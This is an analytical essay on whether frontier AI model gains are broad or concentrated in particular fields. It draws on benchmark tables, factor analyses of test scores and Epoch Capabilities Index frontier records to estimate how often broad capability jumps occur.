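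GPT-6.2 Astra followed the same pattern in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra, with particular strengths in science, factual knowledge, 3D design and robotics. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, which include gains of nine points on Terminal-Bench-Science and 5.2 on a test of professional work. These are solid gains in several fields after less than three months, though much smaller than GPT-6 Astra's largest.

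### Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model that scored above GPT-6.2 Astra on the index, and it has the strongest evidence of gains across many fields at once. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares it with Fable 5.1 on 14 benchmarks, and Fable 5.2 scored higher on all of them. The table also includes Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released between the two. The security and protein design scores in the Fable columns are for the Mythos versions of the same models, which have fewer restrictions.

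| Field | Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Log-odds gain over Fable 5.1 | Log-odds gain over Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | RoboDojo Sim | 27.6 | 39.4 | 64.9 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Charts | Chartography | 44.8 | 64.4 | 73.4 | 1.22 | 0.42 |
| Remote work | Remote Labor Index | 17.9 | 21.3 | 41.3 | 1.17 | 0.96 |
| Scientific research | Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6 | 58.7 | 74.6 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
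| Security | CVE Rediscovery | 78.3 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 31.4 | 42.5 | 51.4 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Web search | WANDR | 68.7 | 72.3 | 82.1 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Software | FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4 | 45.5 | 49.1 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Security | CyScenarioBench | 61.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Software | FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.1 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
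| Protein design | De novo binder design | 79.1 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6 | 67.7 | 74.2 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Office work | AA-Briefcase | 61.5 | 61.2 | 66.1 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The average gain over Fable 5.1 is 0.78. The four largest gains are in robotics, reading charts, remote freelance work and scientific research, not software. The average gain over Opus 5.5 is 0.47, so about two fifths of the gain over Fable 5.1 had already come with Opus 5.5.

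Most of the benchmarks have too little history to judge whether Fable 5.2's gains were above trend, but OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra includes scores for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on a few of them. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the log-odds gain was 1.41 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 0.78 on AutomationBench. Fable 5.2's gains of 0.97 and 0.84 on these benchmarks seem in line with that trend. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, Fable 5.2 gained much more than Fable 5.1 had.

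Anthropic chose these 14 tests, which cover a wide range of work but don't measure writing, languages or recall of isolated facts. By late 2026, gains across many fields seem to have become normal for leading models, so it is harder for any one release to stand out for the breadth of its gains.

### Judging research proposals

Not every ability improved with the rest. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good AI safety research proposal from a worse one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt confident.

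Guessing would score 50%, and other researchers would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both are among the best models at agent tasks. Nearly all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten points for each model, so it can't rank models or detect a modest improvement, but it could detect a large one. Going from chance to the researchers' 77% would be a log-odds gain of 1.21, about the size of Fable 5.2's gain on charts, and none of the models came close to a gain of that size.

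Part of the difficulty may be specific to the format. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. But the result also fits what Anthropic's staff had noticed in daily use. When 18 of them assessed Mythos Preview in the spring, they reported weaknesses including taste, checking its own work and managing vague, week-long tasks.

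## Were the gains shared across fields or concentrated in mathematics and coding?

For each release, the table below lists the earlier model it is compared with, the share of scores that rose, the average log-odds gains and their spread across fields. The last column counts the fields with an average gain of at least 0.41, which is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 60%. o1 appears twice because OpenAI and the comparison site LLMBase used different tests.

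| Release | Compared with | Scores that rose | Mathematics | Coding and security | Other fields | Fields that gained at least 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Its 1.3-billion version | 14 of 14 | over 6 | none | 0.86 | 6 of 7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-3.5 | 7 of 7 | 2.16 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 6 of 6 |
| o1 (2024), OpenAI's tests | GPT-4o | 7 of 7 | 2.10 | rating only | 0.66 | 3 of 4 |
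| o1 (2024), LLMBase's tests | GPT-4o | 10 of 10 | 2.51 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 7 of 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 18 of 20 | 1.59 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | GPT-4o | 7 of 7 | 1.73 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 of 17 | 4.02 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 7 of 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 of 14 | none | 0.71 | 0.80 | 11 of 12 |

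The figures for GPT-3's gains exclude translation because BLEU, the translation metric, doesn't measure the share of correct answers. The mathematics figure comes from three-digit addition, on which the small version of GPT-3 scored almost zero.

Nearly every score rose at every release, including GPT-4.5, which many early users found disappointing. The share of scores that rose is therefore a poor way to tell a major advance from an ordinary update.

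Mathematics gained the most in every comparison that included it. Its gain was about twice the average for other fields with GPT-4, two to three times with o1, three times with GPT-4.5 and four times with R1. The ratio for Mythos Preview was about five, but it depends on a contest with six problems.

Coding gained more than other fields in only two of the six comparisons that have averages for both, R1 and Mythos Preview. For both o1 and R1, the coding gains closest to those in mathematics were on contest-style problems.

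R1's gains were clearly narrower than GPT-4's. How broad o1's gains look depends on who chose the tests, since outside mathematics and coding it averages 0.66 on OpenAI's list and 1.10 on LLMBase's. Neither list includes writing or recall of isolated facts, where o1 improved little. The two Claude models of 2026 fall between R1 and GPT-4 outside mathematics and coding.

These comparisons are rough. The tests differ from row to row, and so does the time between the two models.

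### Scores in different fields rise together

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks in a subset of its collection, using many more models than a handful of famous releases. The correlation is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

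Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and its method notes swap the 0.68 and the 0.79. This section uses the order in Epoch AI's summary, which makes more sense. On these figures, a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

Such correlations mean that many tests can contain little independent evidence. Suppose that N tests have the same variance and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (N−1)r)/N times the variance of a single test, whereas for n independent tests it would be 1/n times as large. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests:

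n = N / (1 + (N−1)r).

For 17 tests with a correlation of 0.73, this is 17/12.68, or about 1.3. Using 15 tests also gives about 1.3, so Epoch AI's inconsistency makes no difference. However many such tests are added, the effective number stays below 1/r, which is 1.37 here. The calculation is approximate because real pairs of tests are not all equally correlated and the formula assumes ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

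Principal component analysis gives a similar result. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible, then another that explains as much as possible of the rest. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first of these sums, or components, captures about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it amounts to a general score.

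The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to agent tasks, such as office work on a computer, and negative weight to tests of video, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which could strengthen any pattern already in the known scores.

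### High correlations can hide uneven gains

These correlations reflect how good models are, not how much they improved at one release. The difference matters because the models came out years apart, and later ones are better at almost everything.

Suppose five successive models score 20, 40, 45, 65 and 70 on a mathematics test, and 20, 25, 45, 50 and 70 on a writing test. The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation between the scores is 1. But each model after the first gains 20 points on one test and only 5 on the other, so the correlation between the gains is −1.

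Epoch AI acknowledges part of this problem. METR's time horizon covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in much the same order. Rankings on a benchmark that covers only recent models can differ more from those on other tests.

The effective number of independent tests of breadth is therefore uncertain. The 17 tests would count as 17 independent ones if their gains at a single release were uncorrelated, but as about three if the gains had a correlation of 0.3 between tests.

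Paired scores from successive releases come closer to what we need. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected coding scores (SWE-bench Verified) and science scores (GPQA Diamond) for 34 models from 10 developers. The correlation was 0.72, and the best-fitting line was

science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4.

Amin concludes that coding and science reinforce each other. But the models in the analysis date from June 2024 to March 2026, so general progress over that period could produce much of the correlation between the two. The pattern can look very different when OpenAI's models are compared one release at a time. The table gives log-odds gains calculated from Amin's scores, with one correction.

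| Step | Coding gain | Science gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| o1 to o3 | 1.17 | 0.34 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The correction changes o3's science score from 87.7%, the score of OpenAI's December 2024 preview, to 83.3%, the score of the released model. Amin had combined the preview's science score with the released model's coding score.

From GPT-4o to o3, coding gained 1.50 and science gained 1.46, but most of the science gain came with o1 and most of the coding gain with o3. Comparing only GPT-4o and o3 would miss this difference in timing. The example covers only one developer and two tests, and developers reported most of the scores themselves.

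Amin focuses mainly on how far each model's science score lies above or below the line. Anthropic's models tend to be below it, so they are relatively strong in coding, while Google's tend to be above it. The slope also varies fivefold between developers, from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google, though Amin bases each slope on only 4 to 10 models.

Some claims about individual developers look doubtful, including Amin's that DeepSeek shifted steadily from science towards coding over four releases, with its science score moving from 11.2 points above the line to 4.7 below. The science score listed for DeepSeek-V3, 75.9%, is DeepSeek's reported MMLU-Pro score. V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, which puts it 8.8 points below the line instead of 8.0 above, so the four releases no longer show a steady shift.

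Anthropic's apparent swings between coding and science may also simply reflect differences between its model lines. Its two lowest points since the start of 2025 are Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belong to cheaper lines than the Opus models that Amin treats as recoveries.

Running GPT-5.4 at two reasoning settings gives a firmer result. At the higher setting, its science score rose 7.8 points relative to the line, with no further training. So the balance between fields depends partly on how long a model reasons, and a comparison of two releases at different settings can show a shift unrelated to what the models learned.

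### What remains after removing the time trend

Another way to reduce the effect of time is to check whether models that are ahead of their time in one field are also ahead in others. Krakauer (2026) did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using methods from intelligence research. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single dimension that typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people.

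Krakauer looked at 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. One general factor accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis using only each model's distance from the line. The factor's share fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten pairwise correlations stayed positive.

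This is better evidence for shared progress than the raw correlations, but it doesn't measure the gains at a single release. If a model is ahead of the trend in two fields, its predecessor may already have been just as far ahead in one of them.

The drop is less certain in a larger sample. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, with 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting). Only 96 configurations had all 12 scores. Among these, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the tests share, and 59.6% after adjusting for release date. The drop is 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could be zero or twice as large as estimated.

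Successful models may have size in common as well as release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in open models' benchmark scores is largely a proxy for size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. At 0.48, a very large set of tests would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

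The adjustments remove real progress along with any misleading trend. Later and larger models really are better, and if scale raises scores in every field, that is the kind of shared gain a broad jump requires.

Other studies also find one strong factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed answers from more than 4,000 open models and settled on a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Many of those models are variants of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

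The separate factors add a little information beyond a simple average of benchmark scores. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agent work from scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance, while three factors explained 81%. Using three factors also improved predictions for most of the academic and coding tests, so the extra information isn't specific to professional work. However, the simple average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

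### Did the general factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

If reasoning models improved mostly in a few fields, one factor should explain less of the differences between them. Krakauer reports just such a fall. On a set of four tests (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval), the general factor's share was:

- 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024
- 80% for seven models from April to September 2024
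- 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived

The last figure is too weak to support a conclusion because it comes from only four models and four tests, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a significance test. In every group large enough to test, one factor was significant and a second was not.

The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on reasoning models, because the fall from 92% to 80% came before OpenAI released o1-preview. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers starting to specialise, with new model designs, more training on code and the use of tools.

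Saturation is another possible cause, since by 2025 leading models scored near the maximum on GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU. When every model scores in the nineties, small errors account for much of the difference between them, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

After Krakauer also removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But simple arithmetic produces nearly the same result. When five tests count about equally, removing the general factor is much like subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on some tests must be below it on others. If the remainders have equal variances, their average correlation would be about −0.25.

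The remainders don't seem to separate mathematics from everything else. MATH, which tests competition mathematics, grouped with the science test GPQA Diamond, while GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics, grouped with the coding test HumanEval. This may reflect difficulty more than subject, because GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than the other two.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

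Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether progress accelerated across four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted scores up to six months ahead.

Progress on the first three measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, and separate straight lines for reasoning and other models fitted the data best. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted it best.

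The agreement among three of the four measures is less broad than it sounds, because the three overlap. Most of METR's tasks involve software. The ECI and Epoch AI's mathematics index both include FrontierMath and a mock AIME. Epoch AI warns that all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted and where a program can check the answers. Its study has no separate measure of writing, languages or factual recall.

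Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, even though it is also a coding test. Models write programs that learn from data, with five attempts per problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits. If so, a task's similarity to the training matters more than its subject. R1's results fit this explanation, since its coding gains were largest on the kind of problem it had trained on most.

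This evidence is suggestive at best. WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change in the pace of progress.

The ECI's acceleration alone doesn't show whether the gains were broad or concentrated, since a large gain in one field can raise the index as much as modest gains in many. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite excelling in its own field.

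Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software can show whether a model is stronger in one field than the other, but not which field has improved faster over the long run. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in most generations, Claude models have been stronger in software than their general index implies. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general index in that field.

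### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores in different fields rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* lists the cause of these correlations as one of the nine.

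The median correlation between test scores is 0.79 within a subject and 0.68 across subjects, so the subject of a test seems to matter little. This supports the deep explanation. If developers had developed each skill separately, with different budgets and priorities, we might expect scores on two mathematics tests to correlate far more strongly than scores on a mathematics test and a coding test. Krakauer's correlations also stayed positive after the time trend was removed, so later models being better at everything is not the whole explanation.

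Single releases provide more direct evidence that gains were shared across fields. GPT-4 improved on exams from law to wine mainly because it had learned to predict text. The same kind of learning had earlier helped general models overtake programs built for single language tasks. Even R1's training on tasks with checkable answers raised its scores on humanities exams.

The contingent explanation can plausibly account for the correlations. A rich developer can pay for data in every field, while a poorer one can afford it in only a few. The rich developer's model would lead on nearly all tests, and one factor would explain most of the differences in scores, even if progress in one field didn't help in the others.

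Developers also invest heavily in specialised data and in practice environments for particular industries, which suggests that no single ability improves everything. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a developer might buy practice tasks in many fields even if what a model learned in one field carried over to others.

Epoch AI considers Claude's profile a small piece of evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The uneven gains from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 also point to this view, as does R1's improvement in writing, which came mostly when DeepSeek began training it on general requests.

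Broad gains are possible under either explanation. In a deep world, models improve even in fields that developers neglect, whereas Epoch AI argues that in a contingent world every point on every benchmark requires investment, so progress stays broad only as long as investment in many fields continues.

### What happens on an unfamiliar test?

The two explanations lead to the most clearly different predictions for a test unlike anything in a model's training. If the deep explanation is right, a release that is much better in general should also do much better on that test, and the ECI formula predicts how much better, given the test's slope. If the contingent explanation is right, the score should hardly change until developers start training for something similar, and then it could rise quickly even if the general index did not.

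Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training and can't be sure which tasks are unfamiliar. Epoch AI also suspects that people pay more attention to benchmarks where the best models do badly. Looking only at well-known failures would make the contingent explanation seem stronger than it is.

Haznitrama and colleagues provide one partial test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models:

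- **Pattern matrices:** the model works out which item completes a grid, either from pictures or from text symbols.
- **Hidden tokens:** the model searches a set of boxes without reopening ones it has already ruled out.
- **Card sorting:** the model has to discover a sorting rule from feedback, then notice when the rule changes.

The models' average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on the picture version of the matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Across six models, the picture-version scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles.

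The low correlation is based on only ten models, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result also reflects how well models handle images as much as how well they reason, since they generally did worse when information came as images. The tests are not wholly unfamiliar either, because they are old, well-known kinds that the models may have read about.

Haznitrama and colleagues also turned reasoning off in four models, and their scores on multiple-choice matrices in text form rose. Long chains of thought seemed to lead the models towards tempting wrong options. This is a reason not to treat reasoning as the one ability that improves everything, though it doesn't refute the deep explanation, which concerns general ability rather than the length of an answer.

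Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a more unusual test, EBR-bench, which has models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers to see whether they improve by learning from their mistakes. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that they did. Nearly all the leading models also scored close to chance on the test of judging research proposals. Both results show that strong models can lack abilities that standard benchmarks don't measure. They don't yet show whether these abilities will improve with general progress or require specific training, because models haven't clearly improved on either test.

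WeirdML is more useful here because its scores have risen for years without any known effort by developers to train for its setup. That is hard to explain if every gain needs a separate effort. But if a single ability drove every gain, we would expect WeirdML scores to have sped up when mathematics scores did, and they didn't. A mixture fits better, in which general progress raises most scores at a moderate pace and targeted training adds a larger gain in the fields that developers choose. This would account for both GPT-4's fairly even gains, through general progress, and R1's lopsided ones, through targeted training.

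## How often has a broad jump happened?

Counting broad jumps requires a measure that covers every leading release. No single benchmark does, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, comes closest. The scale is linear, and according to Epoch AI a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, so gains from different years can be compared. But the ECI doesn't show which fields improved, so a large gain on it is only a possible broad jump.

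### Frontier records since GPT-4

The table lists the 17 frontier records that followed GPT-4, which scored 126.2, using data Epoch AI collected on September 1, 2026. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning training and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by about 14. The fourth column converts each step into months of progress at the earlier pace of 6 points a year. The last column shows how far each model is above or below the line for its type.

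| Release | Date | Step in ECI points | Months of progress at the earlier pace | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.3 | 1 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 1.1 | 2 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.2 | 2 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.2 | 2 | −1.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 | 13 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | 12 | +1.6 |
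| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2.0 | 4 | −0.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.4 | 5 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.3 | 1 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 2.8 | 6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 2.0 | 4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 1.2 | 2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 2.3 | 5 | +0.3 |
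| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | 6 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.8 | 2 | +0.5 |

Only o1-mini and o1 raised the frontier by more than five points. The next largest step, from GPT-5.5 Pro, was about half that size, and the median step was 2.0. Together, o1-mini and o1 account for 35% of the frontier's total rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

o1-mini, the small model that did poorly at agent tasks, holds the record. Its 0.9-point lead over o1-preview, released the same day, is well within the margin of error. If o1-preview held the record instead, the two steps would be 5.8 and 6.9 points.

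The size of the o1-mini step is also uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a fixed score of 130, and the 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the step could be from 3 to 8 points. Many of the smaller steps could be zero. For example, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but each model's interval is about six points wide.

A step is more surprising if it comes soon after the previous record. The o1-mini step equaled about 1.1 years of progress at 6 points a year, but it came only 12 weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it put the frontier about 0.9 years ahead of that pace. o1 added another 0.7 years, for a total of 1.6.

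That total depends heavily on the rate of progress used to set the schedule. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier rose by 3 points a year, and at that rate o1 put it 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Including models from before GPT-4 raises the estimated rate to 8.3 points a year and reduces the lead to one year.

GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 are close to the trend line for reasoning models. GPT-5, which many users found underwhelming, is 0.1 points below it. Claude Fable 5 is 0.5 points above it, or about two weeks ahead. Both were large improvements on models from a year earlier, but the frontier was already rising fast enough to account for those gains.

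The same seems to be true of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president called a generational leap. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists its score as 166 on September 16, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Extending the line for reasoning models to the model's release date gives 165.3. The comparison is slightly rough because scores shift whenever new results enter the index. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 161.1 to 162 in those two weeks.

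The series is hard to extend past that point because the index has a new statistical method, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 4, 2026. The scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the missing GPT-3

The standard index leaves out models from before 2023. For an earlier analysis, Epoch AI relaxed its rules, accepting as few as three benchmark scores for older models, and extended the record back to December 2021. Its first five frontier models were:

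| Release | Date | ECI | Uncertainty range | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 8, 2021 | 104.0 | 82 to 110 | none |
| GLaM (Google) | December 13, 2021 | 109.0 | 89 to 116 | 5.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | January 2022 | 110.0 | 94 to 127 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 | 7.2 |

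GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made larger steps than o1-mini or o1 on these estimates, but the ranges are far too wide to rank the releases. The range for Megatron-Turing NLG covers 33 points and includes the central estimates for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The ranges for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap by more than seven points, which is as large as the step between them.

Estimates from before 2023 are imprecise because few benchmarks from that time have scores for many models, and even fewer connect those models to recent ones. Epoch's researchers advise caution with any single estimate from that period.

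GPT-4's step also looks less exceptional after adjusting for time. It came a year after GPT-3.5, and the frontier was rising by about 8.3 points a year in this dataset, so a 7.2-point step was slightly below the trend. GPT-3.5 arrived only 46 days after the previous record and was about 0.9 years ahead of the trend, roughly the same as o1-mini. However, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. If it had published the scores then, GPT-4 would have been about half a year ahead of the trend.

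GPT-3 has no comparable value. Even with the relaxed rules, only two models from 2019 and 2020 had enough scores, so the analysis starts later. The closest entry is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, which scored 104.6 with a range of 80 to 112. That score doesn't show how much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2, because GPT-2 has no score to subtract.

METR's time horizon measure goes back to GPT-2, and it ranks the famous releases very differently. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, GPT-3 could complete tasks that take a person about nine seconds, four times as long as the tasks GPT-2 could complete. The GPT-2 figure is so uncertain that its range begins at zero.

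On this mostly software-based measure, GPT-4 made a much bigger jump than the first reasoning models did. GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes, nearly nine times that of GPT-3.5. The horizon of o1-preview was 22 minutes, compared with 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that of o1 was 39 minutes, compared with 30 for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Was 2024 a jump or a faster pace?

With only a few data points, a sudden jump in the frontier can look like the start of a faster rise. But the two imply different numbers of events, and Epoch AI and its later studies have fitted the data both ways.

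The earlier fit uses two straight segments that must meet, so the slope can change but the line can't jump. The best fit bends on April 8, 2024, with the frontier rising by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. A measure that penalizes extra parameters favors this bent line over a single straight one by about 13 to 1, and a version with a stricter penalty favors it by about 6 to 1. The bent line also beat the straight one in 80% to 90% of 2,000 random resamples of the data.

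The date is surprising because OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until September 2024. The 90% interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so even its latest date is before that release. This timing could suggest that reasoning models didn't cause the acceleration.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a continuous line can't jump and has to bend early to reach scores that rose suddenly. For example, Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis has separate lines for reasoning models and other models. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, and it was also steeper. If extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. A continuous line that followed both would have to bend there, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

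The older dataset appears to misdate a Gemini 1.5 Pro score. It lists a record of 132.3 in May 2024, but in the newer dataset the May version scores 127.2 and a September version scores 132.7. Correcting this has a smaller effect, moving the best bend only a few weeks later.

The separate lines show a jump of 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of earlier progress, and a pace that more than doubled. In Epoch AI's four-measure study, this description fit best overall on the three measures that sped up, but on any one of them some smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well. The data alone are not enough to show which description is right, and Epoch AI has acknowledged elsewhere that a single breakpoint is a simplification.

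Pairs of closely related models offer better evidence. DeepSeek's R1 scores 6.6 points higher on the index than V3, which was built on the same base model. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day, and the one that reasons at length scores 5.7 points higher. Both gains are close to the o1-mini step. Reasoning training and longer answers seem to have given models a one-off gain of about six points, which looks much more like a jump than a gradual bend.

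A one-off gain would raise the trend line without making it steeper, so it doesn't explain the faster pace afterwards. Developers were using more reinforcement learning and longer answers over the same months, so the pace may have quickened because later models received more of both.

The continuous line shows no jump in 2024, only one change of pace, while the separate lines show one jump. Counting every step of more than five points gives two jumps. One seems the most reasonable count, because the same developer released o1-mini and o1 within about three months of each other, using the same method.

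### From a count to a rate

The usual list of broad jumps has three events: GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models that began in 2024. About six and a half years passed between the GPT-3 paper and December 2026, so the base rate is 3/6.5, or 0.46 broad jumps a year.

Turning that into a probability requires an assumption about timing. The simplest is that jumps occur independently and at a constant average rate λ, as in a Poisson process. Then

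chance of at least one jump in a year = 1 − e^(−λ).

With λ = 0.46, the chance is 37%.

Three events are too few to estimate λ precisely. A Jeffreys prior, a common starting assumption that adds very little information, gives λ a gamma distribution with shape n + 1/2 and rate T after n events in T years. For three events in 6.5 years, the middle 90% of that distribution runs from 0.17 to 1.08 a year, or from about one broad jump every six years to slightly more than one a year. Across that range, the chance of at least one in the next year is 15% to 66%.

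Counting three broad jumps probably overestimates how often they happen, because the period starts with GPT-3 and so was certain to include at least one. Leaving out GPT-3 gives two jumps in 6.5 years, or 0.31 a year, and lowers the estimated chance of at least one in a year to 26%.

The same data also give a rate per release of 12%, with a 90% interval of about 3% to 29%, since two of the 17 frontier records after GPT-4 were jumps of more than five points. The rate is about 6% if o1-mini and o1 count as one event.

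A rate per record is a poor basis for a forecast, because a developer that splits the same progress across more releases sets more records without making a jump more likely. Developers set nine records in the year to June 2026, compared with one in the year after GPT-4. At 12% per record, nine records would give a 68% chance of at least one jump.

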